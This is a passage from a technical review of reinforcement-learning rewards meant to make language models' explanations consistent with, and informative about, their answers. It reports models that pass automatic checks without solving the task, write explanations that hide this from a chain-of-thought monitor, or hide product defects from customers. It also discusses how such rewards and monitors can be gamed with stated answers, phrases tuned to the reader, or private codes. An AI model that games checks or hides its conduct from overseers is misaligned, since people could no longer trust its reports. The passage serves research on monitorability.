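Reinforcement learning can provide such a reward because it scores the text the model has written. The trainer samples an explanation r and a label c, gives r to a reader, and checks whether the reader can recover the answer. The reader can be another model, the same model asked again, or a list of words. It doesn't have to supply a gradient, because training raises or lowers the probability of the sampled words according to the output's advantage. In the code experiment, a reader given "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" would infer O(n), which contradicts the O(n²) in the tag. The output would get no reward, and training would make those words less likely, whatever the hidden states encoded.

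The weakness of this method is that a reader given more than the explanation, such as the input x, may find the answer there and ignore the explanation.

### Asking for the answer a second time

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the model as its own reader. Their method, ACRE, has the model explain and answer a multiple-choice question about a video or image. It then shuffles the answer options, gives the model its own explanation again, and has it choose a second time. With the best weights they found, the bonus on top of the ordinary reward is:

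- 1 if both answers are correct
- 0.9 if exactly one is correct
- 0.3 if both are the same wrong answer
- 0 if they are two different wrong answers

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,200 questions. Compared with rewarding only the answer, their method raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two sets of mathematics questions. On MMVU, a set of expert-level video questions, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.8% of explanations consistent with the answer, up from 79.7%. The share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling rose much more, from 49.8% to 74.6%.

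MMVU accounts for nearly three quarters of the video gain, and the researchers also used it to choose the weights, so the accuracy figures are probably slightly inflated. But the gain doesn't depend on the exact weights, since every setting they tried scored at least 62.9% on MMVU, compared with 60.8% for answer-only reward.

Shuffling the options mainly catches explanations that end with a phrase like "the answer is (C)", because C is a different option after the shuffle. On one benchmark, a model with only supervised training kept its answer after the shuffle 5.9% of the time. Random guessing among four options would match the original answer 25% of the time, so the model was probably following the letter.

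But the model still has the video when it answers again. If it can answer from the video alone, it will give the same correct answer twice and receive the full bonus even if the explanation is useless. ACRE therefore does more to discourage misleading explanations than to encourage informative ones.

### Measuring how likely the explanation makes the answer

A probability gives a finer measure than a second answer. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, calculate a bonus in three steps:

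1. Sample several outputs for a question and keep those at or above the group's average accuracy.
2. For each one, have a reference model read the question, video and explanation. Average the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the answer, and cap the result at 0.95.
3. Add 0.5 to the reward of each correct output whose capped probability is no more than 0.01 below the average for the outputs kept.

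The reference model is also given the video, but comparing explanations within a group largely cancels the video's effect. All the explanations in a group concern the same video and the same correct answer, so differences in probability come from the explanations.

The reference starts as a copy of the model. Every 10 steps, its weights become a mix of 99.5% old reference and 0.5% current model. After 1,000 steps, the starting weights still make up about 61% of the reference, so it should be slow to pick up any private code that the model develops.

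The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the next action in videos of everyday activities. On the hardest test, which had new tasks and surroundings, their method raised accuracy from 46.7% with ordinary GRPO to 53.4%, and consistency, as judged by GPT-4.1, from 57.9% to 82.4%. However, the method also removed the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Removing the penalty without adding the bonus gave 51.3% accuracy and 70.0% consistency, so the bonus accounted for only about half of the gain in consistency and a third of the gain in accuracy.

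The researchers also tried having the reference model write an answer from the explanation, and rewarding the explanation if that answer was correct. Consistency reached 86.4%, but accuracy on the hardest test was 49.4%. They attribute this to the noise from sampling a new answer each time.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, apply the same idea to a task much like FEVER, deciding whether a document supports a claim. They first used it to filter explanations written by a larger model. An explanation passed if it lowered the perplexity of the correct label y:

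PPL(y | x, chain of thought, r) < PPL(y | x, chain of thought)

For a one-token label, perplexity is 1/P(y), so the filter keeps explanations that make the correct label more probable. It removed 4,363 of 21,296 examples, about a fifth, even though the larger model had labelled all of them correctly. Some of the removed explanations may have been fine, because the chain of thought could already have made the label almost certain, and then a tiny change in probability determines whether the explanation passes.

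In the reinforcement-learning stage, an output receives a reward of 1 if its label is correct and another 1 if a "novice" model predicts the correct label after reading x and the explanation. Both the trained model and the novice started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding the explanation reward raised the average F1 score over 12 datasets from 85.7 to 86.4. GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness rose from 84.7 to 90.4. Si and colleagues report no consistency rate, and GPT-4.1 rated only explanations attached to correct labels, so these results don't show how the added reward affected explanations of incorrect labels.

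The novice has to be weak enough to need the explanation. When the researchers used the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Think as the novice, the explanation rating fell to 86.5. They suggest that a strong novice ignores a bad explanation and finds the correct label itself, so the bad explanation earns full reward.

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes MARIO, an early attempt at combining such rewards. It rewarded T5-Large for correct answers, plausibility, varied wording and the gain in the correct answer's probability from adding the explanation, P(y | x, r) − P(y | x).

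### Extracting the verdict from the text

The reader can also work out which answer the explanation argues for and compare it with the model's own answer c. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, do this for a model that judges whether an action on a computer or phone screen, such as a click, helps to complete a task. Their reader counts positive expressions such as "valid" and "relevant", and negative ones such as "incorrect" and "error". If there are more positive ones, the implied verdict is yes, and if there are more negative ones, it is no. Qwen3-8B breaks ties by reading the explanation. The reward is:

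R = 0.9 × correct + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistent

The base model was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 738 test cases, consistency rose from 90.51% with ordinary GRPO to 99.59%, so mismatches fell from 70 to 3. Accuracy fell from 66.12% to 65.31%, a difference of six cases. That drop may be noise, since the paper reports 68.02% for its finished model. The consistency figure is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it with the same rule they used for the reward.

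In *CLARity*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using one model for the reward and another for the measurement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on legal and medical exam questions. An untuned copy listed the options each explanation endorsed, and they penalized the trained model if the list didn't match its answer or if the copy couldn't produce a clear list. As measured by DeepSeek-V3, consistency averaged 91.8%, compared with 75.3% when only the answer was rewarded. Accuracy was almost the same, at 61.3% and 61.1%. Some of the gain in consistency may come from other parts of the method, which taught the model to discuss options one at a time and turned easy questions into harder ones.

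### One group of four outputs

Suppose a model samples these four outputs for the Rodney King statement, where the correct label is SUPPORTS:

- **Right and consistent:** the riots happened in Los Angeles County, the most populous county, so SUPPORTS.
- **Right and inconsistent:** the evidence names no county, yet SUPPORTS.
- **Wrong and consistent:** Los Angeles is a city and not a county, so REFUTES.
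- **Wrong and inconsistent:** the riots happened in the most populous county, yet REFUTES.

The table gives each output's reward and, in brackets, its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average. It leaves out format rewards and assumes that the reader always follows the explanation.

| Reward | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
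| Answer only | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.50) |
| Correct + consistent, equal weights | 2 (+1.00) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.00) |
| OS-Oracle | 0.95 (+0.48) | 0.90 (+0.43) | 0.05 (−0.43) | 0 (−0.48) |
| GRPO-CARE | 1.5 (+0.88) | 1 (+0.38) | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−0.63) |
| FaithLens | 2 (+1.00) | 1 (0) | 0 (−1.00) | 1 (0) |
| ACRE | 2 (+0.73) | 1.9 (+0.63) | 0.3 (−0.98) | 0.9 (−0.38) |

Rewarding only the answer reinforces the SUPPORTS output whose explanation contradicts its label as strongly as the one whose explanation agrees. If correctness and consistency have equal weight, the contradictory SUPPORTS earns the same reward as the coherent but wrong REFUTES. If consistency has more weight, the wrong answer earns more. OS-Oracle gives correctness much more weight than consistency. ACRE gives the two correct outputs nearly the same reward, so its bonus works mostly as a second reward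 for accuracy.

The rewards also differ on the two wrong outputs. OS-Oracle compares the explanation with the model's own answer, so it scores the coherent error higher. FaithLens and ACRE score the contradictory output higher because its explanation supports the correct label. GRPO-CARE scores both the same because only correct answers can earn its bonus.

A small weight on consistency can still have a large effect. When all the outputs in a group are right, or all are wrong, only consistency distinguishes their rewards. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. If all 16 outputs in a group are correct and 15 are consistent, the inconsistent one gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether the weight is 0.05 or 5. This may be how OS-Oracle removed nearly all its mismatches with a weight of 0.05. But on questions that the model always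 gets wrong, the same effect trains it to write explanations that support its wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues' results on 2,114 legal questions show what that can look like:

| Training | Right, consistent | Right, inconsistent | Wrong, consistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 951 | 285 | 513 | 365 |
| CLARity | 1,150 | 42 | 840 | 82 |

CLARity produced 526 additional consistent outputs, but 327 of them had wrong answers. The share of consistent outputs with correct answers was 65% after answer-only training and 58% after CLARity. Someone who took a consistent explanation as a sign of a correct answer would therefore be wrong more often with the CLARity-trained model. To avoid this, a designer can reward consistency only when the answer is correct, as GRPO-CARE does.

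### Stating the answer early

The easiest way for an explanation to make its answer recoverable is to state it. Suppose GRPO-CARE's reference model gives four correct explanations probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.60, and the first two open with the answer. The cap lowers the first two to 0.95. The average is then 0.825, so the threshold is 0.815 and only the first two earn the bonus. The cap removes any incentive to go from 0.97 to 0.99, but opening with the answer still gives an explanation an advantage until every explanation does it.

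FaithLens has the same weakness, because the novice can repeat a verdict stated in the explanation. CLARity goes further and penalises explanations that don't make their verdict clear. ACRE resists this best of the four main designs, but only when the explanation names the answer's letter. An explanation that says "the answer is to turn off the tap" still reveals the answer however the options are shuffled.

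In the training logs, the reader's success rate would rise quickly towards its maximum while the explanations got shorter. A trainer can also record how far into the explanation the answer first appears, and how well the reader does with only the first sentence. If the first sentence gets as much reward as the whole explanation, the model has no incentive to write good reasons after it.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) penalises leakage directly. It trains one model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them, and subtracts a penalty if the rewriting makes the correct answer too predictable:

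penalty if PPL(y | x) / PPL(y | x′) > τ

Here x′ is the rewritten question and τ is a threshold. This penalty applies when perplexity falls by a large amount, whereas FaithLens's filter favors a fall in perplexity. The penalty would be hard to use on explanations because a decisive reason also makes the label predictable. The sentence about Los Angeles County could incur the same penalty as "the label is SUPPORTS". Removing copied answers before scoring is more promising.

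### Justifying an answer already chosen

None of these rewards depends on how the model arrived at its answer. A model that needs its explanation to reach SUPPORTS gets the same reward as one that writes the same text to justify a choice it has already made. The next-token loss doesn't distinguish between them either.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses "implicit reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits a loophole and writes a plausible chain of thought that hides it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) points out that a short list of labels is one such loophole, because a model can often earn the reward by guessing. A consistency reward doesn't prevent this, since the model can guess a label and then write an explanation that supports it.

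Cox and colleagues suggest why models might do this even without a loophole. When a model is already confident, more reasoning adds little, so it has an incentive to reason less and to discount anything that contradicts its first answer. A consistency reward probably strengthens that incentive, because an explanation written towards a known answer is unlikely to contradict it.

The usual logs would look good, with accuracy and consistency both rising. If the model is exploiting a loophole, the gap between training and test accuracy may widen, as it did in the gradient-fingerprint study. Without such a gap, the trainer needs another measurement, such as the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately. If that rises as fast as its accuracy with an explanation, the explanation probably isn't contributing much.

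A trainer can also test the reward before using it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to justify given answers, by putting the correct answer in the prompt and asking for "plausible reasoning". If a reward scores such a model's explanations as highly as ordinary ones, it can't detect this kind of justification. I expect all four designs to fail this test.

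ACRE comes closest to resisting it, because the model has to choose again after reading its explanation. Hiding the video the second time would make the test much stricter, but it would also increase the reward for stating the answer in the explanation.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) excludes the answer's tokens from the training update, in a setting without correct labels where the reward comes from a majority vote among the model's own answers. In one example, a model trained the usual way correctly found the values −2/3 and −1, which add up to −5/3, but gave a different final answer. The model trained with the exclusion gave an answer that matched its working. The paper concludes that the answer becomes a consequence of the reasoning, but a matching example can't establish that. The same weights produce the explanation and the answer, so the model can still determine the answer before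 it writes the explanation.

### Wording that suits the reader

A model can also learn which phrases its reader responds to. With OS-Oracle's word lists, "This action is valid and relevant" is enough to match a verdict of yes, although it gives no reason and doesn't mention the screen. If this happened, the listed words would become more common in the logs, Qwen3-8B would have fewer ties to break, and the rule-based score would be near 100%. Scores from a judge not used in the reward would improve less or not at all. Wu and colleagues' 99.59% can't rule this out, because it was computed with the rule.

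Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily help. When Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, their model repeated safe statements such as "The snow leopard is a cat". It wrote incomplete explanations when they also rewarded varied wording.

GRPO-CARE is less vulnerable to this than a word list because its reader is a full language model, and GPT-4.1 independently confirmed the gain in consistency. FaithLens also has some independent support, since GPT-4.1 scored its explanations and the improvement was therefore not visible only to the novice. However, the explanations scored higher when the novice came from the same model family than when it was Qwen2.5-7B (90.4 against 88.4), which could mean that the model learned phrasing that suits Llama.

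ACRE's results show why the independent judge matters. On MMVU, the measure closest to its reward rose by 24.8 points, while GPT-4o-mini's rating of consistency rose by 3.1. The gap doesn't prove that the model was gaming the reward, because a judge would already have counted "the answer is (C)" followed by C as consistent. Human experts checked 50 MMVU examples and found 86% consistent, compared with 82% for answer-only reward, a difference of two explanations.

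## Rewarding explanations that carry information about the output

Another way to score an explanation is to compare it with other explanations the model could have written. If the model would have produced the same output after any of them, the explanation made no difference and gets no reward. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a reward that needs neither correct labels nor a second model. Bakker and Anwar later developed it into a separate training stage.

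Both papers write X for the input, Z for the explanation and O for the output, which can be a label or something longer, such as a program. The reward estimates the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X). This is the quantity I(r; c | x) from earlier, with the whole output in place of the label. It equals the average, over sampled explanations and outputs, of

log π(o | x, z) − log π(o | x)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The second term averages over every explanation the model could write, which is too many to compute. But GRPO already samples a group of n explanations for each input, so the researchers average over those:

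Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(π(oᵢ | x, z₁) + … + π(oᵢ | x, zₙ)) / n]

They then divide by the number of tokens in the output, so that long outputs don't get more reward. Scoring every output under every explanation takes n² evaluations, or 256 for a group of 16, but no extra sampling.

### The reward by hand

Suppose the model writes two explanations for the Rodney King statement. In the first, it writes that Los Angeles County is the most populous county, and it outputs SUPPORTS. In the second, it writes that a city is not a county, and it outputs REFUTES. If SUPPORTS has a probability of 0.9 after the first explanation and 0.1 after the second, its average probability is 0.5, and the reward for the first output is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If SUPPORTS has a probability of 0.9 after both explanations, that reward is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0.

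The reward is negative when an output fits the other explanations better than its own. Suppose a group contains all four combinations of explanation and label, and the model follows each explanation with a probability of 0.9:

| Explanation argues for | Output | Probability after its own explanation | Group average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | SUPPORTS | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| REFUTES | SUPPORTS | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |
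| REFUTES | REFUTES | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| SUPPORTS | REFUTES | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |

The reward strongly discourages contradictions, but it gives the coherent error as much as the correct output.

The reward also can't exceed ln n, where n is the group size. The group average includes the output's likelihood given its own explanation, so the average is at least 1/n of that likelihood. The maximum reward is therefore 0.69 for a group of two and 2.77 for a group of 16, before the division by length.

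The reward vanishes when every explanation leads to the same output, which is a serious problem for short labels. If the model outputs SUPPORTS with near certainty whatever it writes, none of its explanations receives a reward. The same happens if it writes 16 good explanations and uses each one to reach SUPPORTS. Only inputs where the model's output varies give a useful signal. This is less of a problem for programs, because there are many ways to write one and the explanation can affect which one the model chooses. A model could also raise its reward by giving different answers to the same question, each predictable from its own explanation, which would reduce accuracy whenever only one answer is right.

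This reward has an advantage over those that rely on a reader because it is more closely tied to whether the explanation causally affects the output. It scores the same output under different explanations while the input stays fixed, which amounts to a small swap test on every training example. A model that chooses its label from x alone and then writes a fitting explanation can satisfy a reader, but it earns nothing from this reward. The reward doesn't require the reasons themselves to affect the output, though, since an opening sentence that announces the label can change it just as well.

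### Necessary but not sufficient

Let Y be a property of the output that a reader wants to predict from the explanation, such as whether a program really solves its problem. Anwar and colleagues split the information into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is the information the explanation gives about the property, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the output. The proof is to count the explanation's information about O and Y together in two ways. Taking Y first gives the right-hand side. Taking O first gives I(O; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | X, O), whose last term is zero because Y depends only on the input and the output, so the explanation adds nothing about Y once both are known.

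Neither part can be negative. If I(O; Z | X) is zero, then, the explanation reveals nothing about any property of the output. The paper also bounds how much the explanation can help. If δ is the gain in accuracy that the best possible reader gets from it, then

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

With 0.005 nats of information about the property, for example, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

Information about the output is not enough, because all of it may be in the second part. For example, an explanation that lists a program's variable names gives information about the program but not about whether it works.

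An explanation can carry information about the right property and still mislead a person. In a toy model from Bakker and Anwar, an explanation describes either a shortcut or a real solution, and the program then contains one or the other. If the explanation always matches the program and each kind of program occurs half the time, the explanation carries one bit (0.69 nats) of information. It carries just as much if it never matches, but then a person who believes it will be wrong every time.

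Real readers also fall short of the best possible reader, and Anwar and colleagues bound this shortfall using the sum of two errors. The information gap arises when the reader misjudges which output will follow the explanation. Elicitation error arises when the reader would fail to recognise the property even in the output itself. A model that reads its own explanations has no information gap. Since the reward uses the model's own probabilities, it can't penalise an explanation that only the model can interpret.

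This happened in one run of an experiment that pressured models to write unreadable explanations. That run had by far the highest information estimate, but the monitor (a second model that reads the explanations) could not follow the text, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers suggest that another model could compute the probabilities instead, which would give unreadable explanations a low score, but they left this for later work.

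### Adding the reward to ordinary training

Anwar and colleagues added min(a·Î, b) to the usual reward, where a sets the scale and b is a cap. They tested it on Python problems, hard mathematics questions and the translation of mathematical statements into Lean. In each task, a model could pass the automatic check without doing the work properly. The training conditions had led models to cheat this way and to write explanations that hid it. The researchers repeated the training with the information reward added. The monitor had to judge from the explanation whether the model was cheating.

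The fourth column below is the accuracy that a monitor would get by always answering "honest", calculated from the share of outputs that cheated:

| Task | Information reward | Monitor's accuracy | Always answering "honest" | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | No | 28.5% | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| Python | Yes | 88.9% | 88.1% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics | No | 6.4% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 94.3% | 98.7% | 19.0% |
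| Lean | No | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Yes | 51.2% | 74.3% | 23.3% |

The monitor's accuracy, which the paper presents as evidence that the explanations stayed informative, rose mostly because cheating fell. A monitor that ignored the explanations would have done about as well on Python and better on the other two tasks. The fall in cheating is still a substantial result, since the share of Python problems solved came close to the 78.3% that the researchers got by rewarding only real solutions.

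A judge's ratings of coverage are better evidence about the explanations. The judge scored, from 0 to 4, how much of the reasoning behind the output each explanation contained. With the information reward, coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on Python and from 0.97 to 2.47 on Lean, but only from 3.27 to 3.33 on mathematics.

The reward needed a lot of tuning. The size of the estimate differed by almost two orders of magnitude between models, so the researchers used a = 20 for one and a = 100 for another on the same Python task. When they set the cap too high for a 3-billion-parameter model, it wrote degenerate outputs that raised the estimate without solving anything. The reward needs no labels, but a trainer would probably need some labelled examples to choose a and b.

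### A separate training stage

Bakker and Anwar apply the information reward after other training has finished. They use no reward for correct answers and no feedback from a monitor, and they make three changes to the method.

To direct training towards the least informative explanations, the researchers cap the estimates within each group at the 75th percentile before standardising them. Without the cap, the average can rise because good explanations get better while bad ones stay bad. With it, the model gains nothing by improving an explanation that is already above the cap. But standardising can magnify trivial differences, as it did with small consistency rewards. If every explanation leads to SUPPORTS with a probability between 0.997 and 0.999, the advantages are still as large as they would be if the probabilities differed widely.

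The second change limits how far training can alter the outputs that follow a given explanation. The researchers measure the change by the χ² divergence from the original model:

χ² = Σ π_new(o | x, z)² / π_old(o | x, z) − 1

Suppose that after an explanation the original model writes program A 90% of the time and program B 10% of the time. If training changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.64/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 − 1 = 0.11. If training reverses the two probabilities, so that the model now usually writes program B after the same explanation, the divergence is 0.01/0.9 + 0.81/0.1 − 1 = 7.1. Most of the experiments allowed an average divergence between 0.4 and 1.

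The limit therefore makes a private code between explanation and output harder to use, but doesn't rule one out. The limit applies to the average across inputs, so a code that counts as much toward it as the reversal does could still fit within a limit of 1 if the model used it on only a tenth of inputs. The researchers also acknowledge that the limit guarantees nothing.

The third change separates the gradients. The information reward acts only on the explanation's tokens, and the divergence penalty acts only on the output's tokens. Otherwise the model could raise its reward by attaching a distinctive output to each explanation, instead of writing explanations that reveal more about the output. The separation is incomplete because both gradients update the same weights.

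### Restoring shortened explanations

Companies often train models to write shorter explanations because long ones are expensive, and this can remove steps that a reader needs. Bakker and Anwar first shortened the explanations of the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, then tested whether the new stage could restore what was missing. A judge model rated each explanation's coverage and legibility from 0 to 4, and the researchers took the geometric mean. These are the results on GPQA's science questions:

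| Model | Median length in tokens | Mean rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% |
| After shortening | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% |
| After the new stage | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% |

The new stage recovered 56.3% of the lost rating and kept 80.2% of the saving in tokens. It recovered less on questions from other sources, with 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and 23.6% on competition mathematics. In one competition problem, the model had to count the zeros of a function between 0 and 2π, excluding both endpoints. The shortened explanation included the endpoints and led to the answer 150. The restored explanation excluded them and led to the correct answer, 149.

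A control that simply rewarded the model for writing more did slightly better on this measure than the new stage. Its mean rating was 3.70 on GPQA, and it also scored higher on the other two sets of questions. But its explanations on GPQA averaged 754 tokens, compared with 515 for the new stage. Among explanations of 202 to 442 tokens, the new stage raised the rating from 3.40 to 3.50. The information reward therefore seems to improve explanations of a given length, but only slightly.

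The limit on outputs was essential. Without it, accuracy fell to 27.4% and the explanations grew to an average of 1,931 tokens, but their mean rating was 3.25, lower than before the new stage.

The researchers also looked for spans of the explanation that changed the answer. They sampled answers after progressively longer parts of the explanation and counted a span if adding it changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of GPQA explanations with at least one such span rose from 37.4% in the shortened model to 41.9%, compared with 43.9% in the length control. On a set of two-option ethical judgements, the share rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a cue towards one answer. The explanations of these judgements also roughly doubled in length, which gave the model more chances to write such a span. The confidence intervals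 overlap in every comparison, so this is weak evidence that the stage increases causal use of the explanation.

### Revealing the conduct or replacing it

The stage had a much clearer effect on a model that had learned to pass the visible tests on Python problems without solving them. Its explanations almost never disclosed this. Bakker and Anwar reported how often the monitor caught cheating separately from how often it raised a false alarm, which avoids the problem with overall accuracy:

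| Training | Problems solved | Cheating caught | False alarms | Mean explanation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| New stage | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Without the limit on outputs | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Without the focus on poor explanations | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% | 182 |
| Reward for length | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

Length can't explain the result, because the length control wrote explanations of almost the same length and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The monitor caught more cheating in the two versions that left out part of the method, but it also raised many more false alarms.

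An explanation can become more informative about a model's behaviour in two ways. In what the researchers call revelation, the model behaves as before, but its explanation now discloses that behaviour. In replacement, the model switches to different behaviour that fits its explanation. The reward favours neither, and the limit on outputs allows both because it doesn't restrict which explanations the model writes.

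Replacement accounted for much of the change, since the share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. To find out how this happened, the researchers gave explanations from one model to the other and had it write the program:

| Explanation from | Program from | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 12.0% |
| Original model | Retrained model | 10.8% |
| Retrained model | Original model | 47.6% |
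| Retrained model | Retrained model | 48.2% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the explanations. The original model solved four times as many problems when it worked from the retrained model's text, so the text affected the output. This is the best evidence in either paper that a model uses its explanation to produce its answer. It also suggests that training hadn't changed what the explanations meant, because the original model could use them just as well as the retrained model could.

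When the model still cheated, its explanation revealed the cheating to the monitor more often. This could have been because the model now cheated on problems where detection was easier, but the detection rate was almost the same (37.8%) on problems where both models had cheated. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheating programs. A separate judge found that the explanation matched the program in 78.6% of outputs, up from 6.8%. Among the cheating programs, the monitor caught 65 of the 88 whose explanation matched and only 6 of the 56 whose explanation didn't.

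Similarly, a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects did so less often after the new stage, and the monitor caught most of the remaining cases.

### Copied answers

Stating the answer could earn this reward too. Bakker and Anwar measured how much copying the answer would pay by editing explanations for 50 GPQA questions and recomputing the information estimate. The figures are in thousandths of a nat per output token:

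| Explanation | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 100.1 |
| The answer alone | 102.7 |
| The model's own, then the answer | 105.1 |
| One from another question, then the answer | −105.9 |

Replacing the explanation with only its answer raises the estimate by less than 3%, well within the margin of error, so the trained model has little incentive to do it. The researchers find this reassuring, but it also means that the reward barely distinguishes a full explanation from a bare answer. If the models keep giving reasons, it is probably because they learned to in earlier training and because the limit on outputs penalises a bare answer slightly more.

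After the new stage, 34.7% of the explanations in the Python task contained copied code, compared with none before. Deleting the copied passages reduced the share of cheating that the monitor caught only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among explanations without any copying, the monitor caught 27.3%, still far above the original 1.4%. Deleting copies from the GPQA explanations barely changed their ratings.

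Anwar and colleagues tested whether telling a model about the reward would make it copy the answer into its explanations more often. They trained GPT-OSS on GPQA with a prompt explaining that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of explanations containing the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The information estimate rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, though the paper describes this difference as not meaningful. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of outputs, so most of the copying wasn't openly strategic.

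These checks are hard to apply to labels. The detectors look for a copy of the complete output, so they would miss a sentence such as "the evidence therefore backs the statement", which reveals the label in other words. Bakker and Anwar left the ethical judgements and the customer-support task out of their main copying analysis because a one-letter or one-word answer can appear in an explanation for reasons other than copying. For labels like those in FEVER, a trainer would have to remove the concluding sentences and recompute the estimate.

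### Better prediction without more causal influence

Bakker and Anwar also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read part of an explanation and predicted whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose on all three sets. The researchers measured causal influence by cutting explanations short and checking how much this changed the probability of an unsafe response:

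| Benchmark | Monitor's balanced accuracy | Causal influence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 0.041 → 0.015 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 0.051 → 0.048 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 0.042 → 0.044 |

Causal influence stayed about the same on two benchmarks and fell by nearly two thirds on HarmBench. In the Python task, it rose about sixfold on a similar measure.

The monitor improved on HarmBench mainly because the explanations became less misleading. Before training, 68.8% of the partial explanations that preceded a safe response contained a plan to comply with the harmful request, and these plans caused nearly all of the monitor's false alarms. After training, 23.6% did. The trained explanations described the response better, even though they had less influence on whether it was safe.

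This is possible because the reward covers every word of the response, while the causal measure covers only whether the response is unsafe. An explanation can therefore raise the reward by affecting how the model phrases a refusal, even if the request largely determines whether the response is unsafe. When training a model to explain labels, computing the reward on the label alone avoids this mismatch, but the reward is then zero wherever the model gives the same label after every explanation.

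## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's other answers

The information reward compares explanations for a single input. A harder test changes the input and checks whether the explanation still helps a reader predict the model's answer. Suppose the earlier model, which accepts any statement without the word "not", is given a new statement that places the riots in the least populous county in the USA. It answers SUPPORTS again because the statement doesn't contain "not", but a reader who trusted its explanation about Los Angeles County would have predicted REFUTES.

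Researchers call an explanation counterfactually simulatable if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to changed inputs. A reader can recover the label SUPPORTS from "The evidence confirms the statement", but if the statement changes, the reader can only guess that the label stays the same. Agreement across inputs is therefore harder to fake, as long as some of the changes alter the model's label. This still tests only behaviour, so an explanation can pass without describing how the model reached its answer.

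### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts turned this test into a training method. Write x, r and c for the original question, explanation and answer, and x′ and c′ for the changed question and the model's answer to it. The method has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of questions.** In one version, x contains a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and x′ is the same question without it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. The researchers keep these general questions only if the simulator and the trained model disagree about the answer, so the simulator can't succeed by answering x′ itself.
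2. **Run the model on both questions.** It writes one explanation for each question with a cue, or 16 in the general version.
3. **Score each explanation.** F_with is 1 if the simulator predicts c′ correctly from x, r, c and x′, and 0 otherwise. F_without is the same score for a baseline simulator that sees the answer but not the explanation.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** If no explanation for a question passes, an untrained copy of the model rewrites one, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator.
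5. **Train on both kinds.** Explanations that pass become positive examples (r⁺, c⁺), and those that fail become negative ones (r⁻, c⁻).

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, c⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, c⁻ | x))

The weight R is 5 when F_with and F_without disagree, which means the explanation made a difference. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. The researchers also mix in the model's answers to the changed questions to stop those answers from drifting.

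The second term has very little effect if p(r⁻, c⁻ | x) is the probability of the whole text. An explanation with a negative log-probability of 20 nats has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and making it less likely hardly changes log(1 − p). This could explain why Hase and Potts saw little difference between weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1 on this term, but their code may apply the penalty token by token.

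Rewriting matters more because it supplies examples that sampling rarely produces. If a model admits to following a cue once in a hundred outputs, a group of eight samples contains an admission only 8% of the time, and reinforcement learning has no admission to reward in the other groups. Hase and Potts found rewriting five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. In a typical first round with cues, 80% of explanations pass and rewriting fixes 90% of the rest, so 98% of questions have a positive example.

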